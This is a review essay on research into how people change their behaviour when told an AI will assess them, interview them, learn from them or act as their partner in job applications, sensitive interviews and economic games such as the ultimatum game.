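Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse (2026) warn in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, a Harvard Business Review article, that applicants will present themselves more uniformly. This is plausible, because answers already near the top of a scale have little room to differ. But a higher average doesn't by itself make answers more alike, so the warning needs evidence that they also vary less.

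Study 1 asked people how they would approach a task, and they may have answered accurately. Someone who expects a machine to grade her work may really approach it more analytically, just as students adapt their work to an examiner. Even so, the employer would learn less about how she works when no AI is assessing her.

### Trying to change the belief

If applicants shift because of what they believe about AI, changing the belief should undo the shift. In Study 5a, 2,321 people did the ranking task. One group first wrote down reasons their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. Their median was 20, the same as in the group with a human assessor, while the group told only that an algorithm would assess them had a median of 18.

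This supports the explanation, with two complications. First, in a pretest, the writing exercise closed only about half of the gap between what people thought an AI and a human would value, but in the main study it closed the whole gap in behavior. Some participants may have taken the exercise as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Second, 196 people dropped out of the writing group, most of them on the page with the writing task, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups. If people who dislike writing also rank analytical qualities highest, their leaving would move the median in the same direction without anyone changing their mind.

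Study 5b more bluntly told one group that the idea of AI neglecting emotion and intuition was "a misjudgment" and asked them to write a reason why the algorithm might focus on these too. Their median was 21, compared with 20 for people with a human assessor and 19 for people told only about an algorithm, where higher numbers are more intuitive. Dropout was again much higher in the group asked to write a reason.

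The overshoot complicates the researchers' advice to employers. In their Harvard Business Review article, they recommend telling applicants that the AI values creativity, emotional intelligence and intuition. But the people in Study 5b apparently tailored their self-descriptions to what they now thought the assessor liked, rather than going back to describing themselves as they would to a human. An employer who follows the advice may replace a bias toward analysis with a bias toward whatever the notice mentions, although this might still be an improvement if the notice is accurate and every applicant reads it.

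### Applicants who invent things

Making up accomplishments is more serious than emphasizing analysis, and studies have found both increases and decreases in it when applicants are told that an AI will assess them. In *Is anybody listening?*, Langer, König and Hemsing (2020) gave 124 people, mostly German students, a mock interview with recorded answers and told half of them that software would evaluate it. That half reported less deception, gave shorter answers and felt they had less chance to perform.

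*From Opacity to Transparency*, by Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three colleagues, reports the reverse. In its first experiment, 466 people recorded video answers for an invented managerial job. One group learned only that an AI would evaluate them, a second learned that a human would, and a third learned that an AI would, what it would look for, and why. Afterwards they rated statements such as "I told fictional stories to best present my credentials" from 1 to 7. Compared with people who had a human evaluator, those told only about the AI scored 0.45 points higher on these statements and 0.45 points lower on honest self-promotion, and were more stressed. People who got the explanation did not differ significantly from those with a human evaluator on any of these measures.

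To raise the stakes, the researchers then paid people $3 for a short piece of writing and invited them to apply by video interview for a second job that paid $50 for two hours. The 398 applicants knew that 100 of them would be hired. The AI notice alone again increased the amount applicants said they had made up, by 0.42 points compared with a human evaluator, and adding the explanation again lowered it. Most people in every group admitted to making up very little, and the overall average was about 1.5 out of 7.

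Applicants who embellished may not admit it, so the researchers had outside raters watch the interviews and compare each with the applicant's earlier writing sample. The raters saw more embellishment when applicants were told only that an AI would assess them (3.55) than when the evaluator was human (2.92) or the AI was explained (3.05). Each interview had only one rater, but the ratings agreed with the self-reports, so differences in how frankly applicants answered the questionnaire are unlikely to explain the result.

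Several differences between *From Opacity to Transparency* and *Is anybody listening?* might explain their conflicting results. The German students were not competing for a job, answered by voice, and took part before chatbots had made AI familiar. The study by Lakhiwal and colleagues deserves more weight because it is larger, has a replication with a paid job, and checks the self-reports against other people's judgment. But there may be no general rule. Earlier work by Suen and Hung, which Goergen and colleagues cite, found that AI in interviews can increase or decrease faking depending on the interface and on how humans and AI share the evaluation.

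Deception could also affect who gets hired. In the paid-job study, human raters gave lower performance scores to applicants who had received the bare AI notice (d = −0.41). In the first experiment, the interview platform's software, which scores "affinity" from facial expressions, rated people given that notice slightly higher, at 61 out of 100 compared with 57. When human evaluators in a further experiment saw the AI scores, they relied on them and discounted their own judgment, even though the scores did not distinguish honest from deceptive answers.

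According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, applicants who were told that the system would look at their facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords fabricated less than applicants who got no explanation. Employers have traditionally feared that explaining the criteria would help applicants game them. One reason for the result could be that applicants who know the criteria can work on meeting them, while those who don't, as Lakhiwal puts it, throw "the kitchen sink" at the evaluator. Giving the same explanation for a human evaluator made no significant difference, presumably because people think they already know what a human wants.

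### Effort, and who drops out

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) hired 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures. They told half the workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and half that a graduate student would. The best 30 percent of captions for each picture earned a dollar. Workers writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters compared with 229) in less time. They also pasted text into 20 percent of their captions, compared with 10 percent for workers writing for a person, which suggests that they used outside tools, including other AI, twice as often.

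These people were doing a paid task, not applying for a job, but an assessor judged them in much the same way. It is less clear whether their work got worse. ChatGPT gave lower grades to captions written for it than to those written for a person, but human graders gave the captions written for ChatGPT slightly higher marks, apparently because they liked long captions and pasted text. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave higher marks to those written for a human. That comparison is debatable, because the notice made captions longer. The workers wrote longer captions faster, which fits one finding from Study 3 by Goergen and colleagues, whose participants reported putting in less effort under AI assessment.

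Notice of AI assessment could also drive people away. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomized 3,296 real applicants for technology jobs in the United States. The recorded interview format deterred far more applicants than notice of AI did. When applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85 percent did so, but when they were invited to record answers to interview questions with no interviewer present, 40 percent completed the interview. Telling them that an AI, rather than the hiring team, would evaluate the recording changed the completion rate by only 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

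Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool both scored the completed interviews. A year later, the AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting which applicants had found new jobs, left unemployment or reached senior roles. This is evidence against the strongest fears about validity, since about half the applicants had been told when invited that an AI would judge them. A direct test would compare how well the scores predict careers for those applicants and for the ones who expected a human, but these results pool the two groups. Finding a job is also a rough measure of ability, and an applicant who adapts well to one AI assessor may adapt well to the next employer's.

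### Whether the belief will last

Therapy clients seem to get used to a tape recorder, but applicants have less chance to get used to an AI assessor, because a rejection rarely comes with a reason that could correct a wrong theory of how the AI judges them. A student quoted by Lakhiwal and colleagues complained after recorded AI interviews, "There is no way to know what sort of impression I was creating." Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to help much either. In Study 2, the effect did not vary significantly with how much people knew about AI, how they felt about it or how often they used it.

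However, those measures compare different people at one time, and overall opinion about AI may be shifting. People who talk to chatbots about their feelings may stop thinking of AI as purely analytical, and Goergen and colleagues call for tests with newer and more creative systems. No study has tracked this belief in the same people over several years.

Applicants also share theories about AI assessment with each other. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of interviews and Reddit comments about AI interviews, 41 Reddit users and nine interviewees described deliberately choosing keywords. The researchers paraphrase one person as saying that the aim is more to hit the right phrases than to be honest. Others had a chatbot write their answers. Expert advice can encourage the same thinking. In *Why AI job interviews are no laughing matter*, Gloor, Cooper and colleagues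 (2026) recommend that candidates become "bilingual," because humor that wins over a human recruiter may count against them with an AI.

Applicants may be wrong to believe that AI rewards analysis. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models used as screeners favor text resembling their own output, and *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar preference, regardless of the candidate's quality. If applicants learn this, they may stop trying to sound analytical and let a chatbot write for them. Employers would then learn even less about the person than they do from an exaggerated self-rating. The workers who pasted in captions for ChatGPT may have already reached this conclusion, although pasting also saves time.

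## Sensitive questions asked by an AI interviewer

Job applicants who expect an AI to evaluate them try to match what they think it scores highly. An AI that only asks questions could instead make people more open, because many assume that a machine won't judge or lecture them as a doctor might.

*It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, describes a 1973 report that people gave more honest answers about suicidal thoughts to a computer than in a traditional assessment. It also describes a survey method in which the interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, although they know that someone will open the envelope later. A listener who can react immediately seems to inhibit people more than a reader they will never meet.

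### One interviewer with two explanations

Gratch and colleagues tested whether merely believing that a person is listening makes people guarded. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, and each talked to the same animated character on a screen. The character opened with small talk, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with happier subjects. It nodded, asked follow-up questions and offered sympathy.

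The researchers randomly chose what to tell each participant about the character. They told some that it used artificial intelligence to hold the conversation, and others that it was like a puppet and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose its lines. They promised everyone anonymity and said that nobody else would be in the room. In both groups, a hidden person ran the character in some sessions and software ran it in the rest.

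In questionnaires afterwards, participants who expected a computer averaged 16.5 on fear of the interviewer's bad opinion, while those who expected a human operator averaged 18.6. On impression management, the effort to look good to others, the averages were 56.3 and 59.8. These effects are fairly small. The paper reports d = 0.37 for impression management and d = 0.75 for fear, but its averages and test statistic for fear imply about 0.39. Whether a computer or a human actually ran the character made no significant difference to either score. Participants rated the automated version as less usable, probably because it made more mistakes, but they were no more guarded with it.

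The fear scale has a weakness because participants who think the interviewer is only a program will naturally disagree with statements about being afraid that it would notice their shortcomings. The impression management scale avoids this problem by using indirect statements such as "I never regret my decisions," which few people could honestly endorse. But the difference on that scale only just reached statistical significance.

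The researchers also excluded 85 of the 239 participants from the analysis because the software had failed, the hidden operator had learned what the participant believed, or the participant named the wrong controller when questioned afterwards. A clinic can't exclude patients who suspect that someone is listening, so the effect there would probably be smaller.

Neither questionnaire measured what people revealed during the interview, as Gratch and colleagues acknowledge. In a journal article on the work, led by Lucas, observers also rated the people who expected a computer as more willing to reveal things. USC Today, the University of Southern California's news site, went further and reported that people were "more honest about their symptoms" when they believed no human was observing. Showing that would have required comparing the answers with something the researchers already knew about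 each person, as Henry and colleagues did with patients' depression questionnaires. Still, one participant who had heard about the colleague next door complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) tested a virtual interviewer with military service members, who may worry that a record of their symptoms could hurt their careers. The service members reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either the official health form or an anonymized version of it, so anonymity alone can't explain the difference. A conversation may draw out more than a form does. In a second sample, the difference only approached significance.

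### When a machine seems too human

Everyone in the experiment by Gratch and colleagues talked to a character with a face, so it can't show whether the face itself helps. Another experiment randomly assigned 158 students to answer sensitive questions from a computer voice with no face, an animated character or a human interviewer. Students revealed more to the faceless voice than to the two interviewers with faces taken together, based on self-reports and trained judges' scores. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, a short overview of research on chatbots and voice assistants, suggests that people may feel more judged as a machine seems more like a social presence, but acknowledges that studies of social presence conflict.

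In three experiments, however, participants each talked to a person, a humanoid robot and a voice assistant, and overall they revealed more to the person. This may be because people talk partly to be understood. They may prefer to tell an embarrassing secret to a machine that can't think less of them, but still prefer a person when they want sympathy.

A machine's advantage may also fade over time. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people who talked to a virtual character gave increasingly flattering accounts of themselves, while people who used a text-based system became less inclined to. People may start to care how they appear to an animated character as they get used to it, whereas therapy clients seem to forget a tape recorder.

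### Interviewers built on language models

The character in the 2014 experiment chose its questions from a prepared library. An interviewer built on a language model can write new follow-up questions based on a person's answers. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a 2025 review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for subjects such as money and sexuality, where people may change their answers to please a human. But much of the evidence for this is about how comfortable people feel rather than what they admit.

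*AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes two rounds of phone surveys that included questions on personal finances, crime and violence. Most people who answered a follow-up survey said they were at least as comfortable discussing these things with an AI as with a human. But nobody in the first round said they were more comfortable with the AI, and only six people did in the second, so "at least as comfortable" mostly meant that they had no preference. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) cautions that its comfort ratings support no claims about the depth or accuracy of the answers.

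In *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?*, Cheng (2026) randomly assigned 388 Chinese students to either a supportive 10-to-15-minute chat with a language model or a similar task without a conversation. Students who had chatted said they were much more willing to share personal concerns. But neither group talked to a human counselor, and Cheng did not measure what students actually shared. At least one item asked about sharing concerns "with the agent," which the comparison group had never used.

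*MimiTalk* (2025) compares AI and human interviewers and reports that people were franker with the AI about academic integrity and unethical uses of AI. People interviewed by the AI also expressed more trust in AI, typically between 40 and 80 percent, compared with 30 to 70 percent in the human interviews. It is hard to tell which of these answers were more candid, because academics may play down their enthusiasm for AI in front of a colleague or be polite about AI when an AI is asking.

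A small randomized experiment in Copenhagen shows why a longer transcript isn't necessarily more candid. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) assigned university students to a text chat with a trained human interviewer or an AI, and told each student on arrival which it would be. The interviewers asked about a time when the student had needed academic help and got it, and a time when the student had needed help and not asked for it. The second question might be a little embarrassing, but the study was not designed to test sensitive subjects.

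Guven and colleagues analyzed 41 interviews, which took about the same time whether a human or an AI asked the questions. Students interviewed by the AI produced roughly 65 percent more text because it asked more than twice as many questions. Their individual answers were somewhat shorter than those given to human interviewers, although that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes at once. The extra text may therefore reflect the AI's typing speed more than the students' openness.

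Two coders also rated how specific the answers were, from 1 (very vague) to 5 (very detailed), and found no detectable difference. With so few students, though, the true difference could be as large as three quarters of a point. Students used a button to skip a question 22 times, always with the AI. The AI asked more questions, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because the same skip rate would have produced about ten skips with the human interviewers. The skips may have come from only a few students, and some AI questions may have been repetitive. But it is also easier to refuse a machine than a person waiting for an answer.

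Guven and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of telling students about the AI from the effect of the AI's questions. To do that, they would need to give people different explanations of the same interviewer, as Gratch and colleagues did. Guven and colleagues also discarded the four AI interviews from the first day because the system had malfunctioned. Their model was small by current standards, and a better one might ask questions that students are less inclined to skip.

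### Job interviews with a human reader

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which the interviewer varied but human recruiters evaluated every interview. A recruitment firm in the Philippines received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs between March and June 2025. It randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent named Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

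Interviews with the AI covered a median of 9 out of 14 possible topics, compared with 5 in the human interviews. This mainly measures how thorough the interviewer was. A topic counted as covered if the interviewer raised it and the applicant replied with at least three meaningful words, including a relevant keyword. An applicant could meet that standard while hiding the real reason for leaving their last job. Human recruiters also ended many more interviews early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, such as living close enough to the office, which lowered their count.

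Applicants assigned to the AI were more likely to receive an offer (9.73 percent compared with 8.70 percent) and to still be in the job a month after starting (5.42 percent compared with 4.62 percent). *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, calls this unusually direct evidence about outcomes. The retention figures suggest that the AI interviews gave recruiters information at least as useful as human interviews did. If applicants had embellished more for the AI, recruiters would probably have hired more people who soon left.

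However, an applicant who gets the same clear question as everyone else can give a more useful answer without being more candid. In the newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute the better information to the AI's more structured and consistent interviews. Jabarian told Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, that "AI changes how information is expressed in the interview."

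In a survey after the interview, applicants also gave little sign of having felt freer with the AI. Those who had talked to it rated it about as stressful and comfortable as others rated the human recruiters, but less natural. They were less likely to report gender discrimination (3.30 percent compared with 5.98 percent), which fits the idea that a machine seems less judgmental. But only 14 percent of invited applicants completed the survey. About 5 percent of interviews with the AI ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it.

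When applicants could choose, 78 percent chose the AI, and they scored lower on language and analytical tests than those who chose a human. Weaker applicants may have hoped a machine would be more forgiving, even though a human would review the recording. The AI was also the more convenient choice, since it phoned applicants who hadn't decided in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted.

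Applicants had the same reason to hide a plan to quit after two months whichever interviewer they got, because a recruiter would read or hear the answer and make the decision. This may be why comfort barely changed. When an AI makes the decision instead, applicants shape their answers to suit it, as Goergen and colleagues found.

### Feeling freer and saying less

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice bot interviewed 15 students at an American university about how they used AI, and the researchers then asked the students what the interview was like. Five said they felt more at ease, or readier to talk, because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. One said the conversation felt "more anonymous." But a researcher had introduced the study and was sharing the bot's screen on the same video call, and the students had agreed to be recorded. They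 seem to have responded more to the absence of a face and visible reactions than to real privacy.

A student who spoke English as a second language liked that the bot did not get confused. Human listeners sometimes look puzzled or impatient when a speaker struggles for a word, but the bot did not. For people embarrassed by how they speak, this could matter as much as the sensitivity of the subject.

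But some students also put in less effort. One explained, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers." Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing the human listener makes it easier to start talking but weakens the social obligation to elaborate. Both effects could easily occur in the same student, who might admit to a bot that he had used AI to cheat, which he would never tell a professor, and then not bother to explain why.

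The bot's questioning was partly responsible for the shallow answers. Zhang and colleagues coded all 428 of its turns and found that it asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9 percent. In more than a quarter of the turns that contained a question, it asked two or more, although the researchers had instructed it to ask one at a time, and students often answered only the first. The model dates from 2025, and a newer one might probe better, but it would be harder to make people feel that they owe a machine a full answer.

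The students' answers were about as long with the bot (a median of 18.4 words) as in the later conversation with the researcher (18.6 words). The two conversations covered different subjects, so this is a poor comparison, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat it as one. The study had no group that discussed the same questions with a human, so the evidence that answers to the bot were shallower comes from a few students' accounts and from how rarely the bot probed.

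### The assistant and the company behind it

Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 American adults with disabilities, five of them blind or with low vision, about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT. Whether participants opened up or became more careful depended on whom they pictured receiving the information.

Six participants said it was easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people. They said the assistant needed the information to help them and wouldn't judge them. One, who is blind or has low vision, was happier telling an AI than a rideshare driver, because drivers had cancelled rides after learning about the disability. Three others were more guarded with assistants than with a person they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that stores the conversations. One of these three, who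 has a job with confidentiality rules and mentioned a history of data breaches, had never told an assistant about a disability.

The six who spoke more freely knew that a company runs the assistant. Two were concerned about devices that are always listening or how long companies keep data, but none of the six said such concerns affected what they told the assistant about their disability. One had thought about the company and decided not to care. The difference was therefore in the audience they had in mind as they typed, not in what they knew.

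The study is small, and the researchers inferred which audience mattered most from participants' accounts. The link could also run the other way, since a private person may be quicker to think about the company. The experiment by Gratch and colleagues helps because it assigned the belief at random, although the belief concerned a human operator, not a company. Taheri and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that varied who would receive the images. Sixty percent of respondents preferred an AI to a human for reading sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If it shared them with a technology company, only 17 percent of disabled respondents preferred the AI. The drop is large, though these are stated preferences.

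After telling an AI something, people can also start to think about who else might see it. One participant had added their disability to an assistant's permanent instructions because they were tired of repeating it. When the company behind one of their assistants quickly rejected them for an internship, they wondered whether it had looked at their chat history. They had no evidence that it had, but such a suspicion could make people more careful about what they tell an assistant next time.

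Many assistants now remember what users tell them from one conversation to the next. Seven of the 12 participants welcomed this because it saved them from explaining their disability again. But the assistant can also later bring up a remark that the user made for a different purpose. One participant did not mind the assistant knowing about skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health." In Cox's research, people who used a chatbot with no memory between sessions said they did not feel judged, and one compared it to writing a journal.

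One participant, who has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, felt judged by ChatGPT itself. They had asked it which jobs would suit their needs and felt it had in effect told them to toughen up, as many people had. They now use it without an account so that it can't build up a picture of them. One discouraging answer can be enough to change someone's belief that machines don't judge.

Knowing that a person will later read their answers doesn't always make people more guarded. People who seal their answers in an envelope know that someone will read them, and the students who felt freer with the voice bot knew they were taking part in research. The effect seems to depend on what the reader could do with the answer. A researcher who will never meet the respondent can do little harm, whereas an employer can turn down an applicant and an insurer could raise a premium. If so, telling people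 that a researcher will read the transcript should reduce candor less than telling them that an employer will. Some designers prefer to let people change what the reader sees, and *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested ways of editing answers with 188 people who talked to an interview chatbot.

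## Economic games in which players are told an AI is involved

In economic games, any change in behavior shows in the money that players keep or give up. By contrast, when a student says she felt freer with a voice bot, nobody can check whether she told it more than she would have told a person. Researchers running these games have told some players that their choices will train an AI, and others that an AI is making the other player's decisions.

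Much of this work uses the ultimatum game, in which two people divide a sum of money, such as $10. The first player, the proposer, might suggest keeping $8 and giving $2 to the second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the suggested amount. If she refuses, neither gets anything, so she gives up $2 to cost the proposer $8. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, note that people tend to refuse offers below about 30 percent of the total, even though accepting any offer above zero would earn them more, and that a prominent theory attributes this to anger. Refusals therefore show how much money people will give up to uphold a standard of fairness.

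### Giving up money to train an AI

Treiman and colleagues had online participants play the responder for 24 rounds, with offers ranging from $1 to $6 out of $10. They told participants that half the offers came from an AI and half from another person. Of the 213 people in the analysis, 110 had learned beforehand that their choices would train an AI they would encounter in a later session. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI." The other 103 saw neither and were told nothing about training.

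Participants who thought they were training an AI refused more of the $1 to $3 offers, which the researchers classed as unfair, than the control group did. The two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 similarly. The published test statistics imply an effect size (d) of about 0.36 for the unfair offers.

These participants may have acted out of self-interest. They expected the AI to make them offers later, for larger bonuses, so they had reason to teach it to be generous. To test this, a second experiment, with 335 people, added a group who were told that only other people would meet the AI they trained. This group refused unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups refused more often than the control group. The researchers acknowledge that people in the added group may still have hoped strangers would return the favor. The effects were larger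 than in the first experiment, with d between 0.6 and 0.7, although the design had hardly changed, so their true size is uncertain.

Participants who refused an offer gave up less money than its face value. The researchers picked one round at random and paid participants 5 percent of what they had earned in it, so refusing a $2 offer cost ten cents if that round was chosen, and less than half a cent on average. WashU's news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes the cost of fairness as "a few bucks," which is far too high for these two experiments. People accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink with larger sums. But the control group played for the same small sums, so low stakes alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

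The webcam picture is a more serious complication. The researchers meant it to remind participants of the training, but it also suggests that someone is watching, and the control group never saw it. A group that saw the picture but was told nothing about training would show how much of the effect came from feeling watched.

### After the training ended

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), by the same researchers, reports five experiments in which people again refused more unfair offers when they thought they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI the first time still refused more unfair offers than usual.

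Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behavior had become habitual. In the German intensive care unit, by contrast, staff went back to their old rate of hand cleaning as soon as the student with the checklist left. One short online session seems too little to form a habit, though. Someone who turned down $2 last time may do so again to be consistent, or may not believe that the training has stopped. Whatever the explanation, withdrawing the notice did not restore the original behavior, so researchers can't assume that people who once believed they were training an AI will later provide a clean baseline.

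The motive is also unclear. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that participants may not have been thinking about the future, and that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to refuse unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this. In these, the AI would learn to respond to offers, and some participants expected to make offers to it in a later session.

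In this version, greed and fairness favored opposite choices. A participant who accepted $2 would keep the money and teach the AI to settle for $2, so she could offer it very little later. Refusing lost her the $2 and made the AI a tougher opponent. Participants still refused unfair offers, and the researchers concluded that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

The result is good evidence that participants weren't following a plan to make more money. It is weaker evidence that they weren't thinking, because someone could decide after careful thought that an AI should not tolerate unfair offers. Some participants may also have missed how training a responder would benefit them, since seeing this takes an extra step of reasoning.

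These replications all come from the same team, and an earlier experiment by other researchers had a more qualified result. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, used the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has to accept the result. Players knew their choices would train an algorithm whose decisions would affect later participants. They chose equal splits more often, but only if the algorithm might also harm them.

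This conflicts with the finding by Treiman and colleagues that people trained an AI for others as readily as for themselves. The cost of fairness may explain the difference. A responder who refuses a bad offer gives up a small share and punishes the person who made it, whereas a dictator who splits the money equally gives up half of it and punishes nobody. People may be willing to give up a small amount to benefit a stranger but want some benefit of their own before they give up more.

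Notice of training also doesn't always encourage fairness. People who know that a system is learning from them may behave according to what they want it to learn. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. One of the researchers told GovTech that she swipes past some videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them, and this habit helped inspire the experiments.

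### Five games with ChatGPT

A player may also learn that an AI is making the other player's decisions. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,905 people, most of them recruited to resemble the British population in age, gender and education. ChatGPT made decisions for a real participant, who received the money, so a player who treated ChatGPT badly took money from a person.

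The participants played the ultimatum game and four others:

- In the **trust game**, each player starts with 5 points. The first can send 2 points, which the researchers triple to 6, and the second decides how many of the 6 to return.
- In the **prisoner's dilemma**, both players get 5 points if they cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 point and the other gets 8.
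- In the **stag hunt**, both players get 8 points if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. A player who cooperates alone gets 1, and the other gets 5.
- In the **coordination game**, each player names one of five planets. They get 5 points each if they match and 2 if they don't.

Players made two decisions, one that applied if a human was deciding for the partner and one if ChatGPT was. The results below combine the versions of the experiment in which players could decide separately for the two cases.

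| Decision | Human partner | ChatGPT deciding for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: players who sent points | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: points returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: players who cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: players who cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: players who chose the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: points offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
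| Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All the differences are in the direction of worse treatment of ChatGPT, though most are modest and the last is tiny. In the coordination game, players gain nothing by being selfish, so the lower figure probably means they were less sure which planet ChatGPT would name. Having used ChatGPT before did not significantly reduce the effect.

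The players' suspicion of ChatGPT was largely mistaken. It always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and in the ultimatum game it made higher offers than people did and accepted lower ones. A player who expected it to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma could still gain by defecting, which earned 8 points instead of 5. But in the stag hunt, a player who didn't cooperate got 5 points instead of 8, so distrust cost some players money. They couldn't learn this as they played because the researchers gave no feedback between games.

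### Three ways to involve the AI

Dvorak and colleagues also varied how ChatGPT came to decide in a partner's place and what the player knew about it. In one version, ChatGPT replaced the partner with a probability of one half. In another, the partner chose whether to delegate to ChatGPT. In both, the player could respond differently to a human and to ChatGPT. In a third version, the partner could also delegate, but the player would not find out and had to make a single decision for both cases.

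To compare the versions, the researchers combined all the decisions into an index of how much they added to players' earnings. When ChatGPT was brought in by chance, the index averaged 0.65 for decisions toward ChatGPT and 0.69 for decisions toward a human. When the partner had chosen to delegate to ChatGPT, the averages were 0.63 and 0.71. This suggests that people mind an AI somewhat more when their partner chose it, although the study found no significant difference between the two versions on a narrower measure of generosity and cooperation.

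When players could not tell who was deciding, the index was 0.71, about the same as for a known human. They said afterwards that they expected others to delegate often, so they had not overlooked the AI. Partners actually delegated 41 percent of these decisions. If players had averaged their treatment of a human and of ChatGPT, weighted by that rate, the index would have been about 0.68.

The researchers suggest that people who are unsure whether their partner is an AI behave as if it is human. They may not want to risk being unkind to a person, even if they would be less generous to a partner they knew was an AI. This would explain why knowing that an AI might be involved had little effect, while knowing that one was involved made people less cooperative.

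A possible flaw in the comparison is that asking players for separate decisions toward a human and toward ChatGPT may suggest that the two decisions should differ, while players who made one decision got no such hint. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, given other studies in which each player faced only one kind of partner.

Notice also affected the people who used the AI. Participants delegated 38 percent of decisions to ChatGPT when the other player would know, compared with 41 percent when the other player would not. The gap is small, but it suggests that some people expected to be worse off if the other player knew they had used ChatGPT.

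### Players labeled as AI

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, told some players that their partner was a bot and others that it was a human. The partner was always a simple program that behaved the same way under either label. In the first of two experiments, with 2,053 Americans, the odds of cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma were about a third as high among people told they were playing a bot as among those told they were playing a human (odds ratio 0.35). As in the training experiments, the effect outlasted the notice. When everyone then played ten rounds with a new partner who really was human, people whose first partner had supposedly been a bot were still less cooperative than the others (odds ratio 0.48).

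In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw labels describing the other two as human or AI, but every player was human and none knew their own label. In groups with both labels, players labeled as AI earned about 18 percent less per round (£0.73 compared with £0.88).

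Other players included those labeled as AI in agreements nearly as often as those labeled human, so most of the loss came from worse terms. A player facing one opponent of each kind typically began by offering the "AI" about two and a half points and the "human" more than three. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds with the same partners, which is evidence against the idea that people only need time to get used to an AI. It was also about the same size when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. About 9 percent of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the labels, so the measured gap may be slightly too small.

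These studies agree with a broader review, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 162 studies comparing how people treat artificial agents and humans who perform equally well. People were less generous and cooperative toward the artificial agents, but trusted them about as much. The lower trust in ChatGPT that Dvorak and colleagues found may therefore not be typical. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) reports that Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated with both equally.

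### What people will accept from an AI

Results from the ultimatum game conflict on whether people are stricter with an AI than with a person. In an experiment by Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026), people who thought an AI had made the offer behaved more like someone who cares only about money. Whitehead reports in *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* that the offer was 10 cents out of a dollar, and that people were significantly more likely to accept it from an AI than from a human.

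The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is rational. On a scale from feeling to reason, with a maximum of 9, participants rated AI decisions at 8.35 and a typical human's at 4.33, according to PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?* The job applicants studied by Goergen and colleagues held a similar belief and presented themselves as more analytical. In the games, people seem to have become more calculating in both their choices and how they described themselves.

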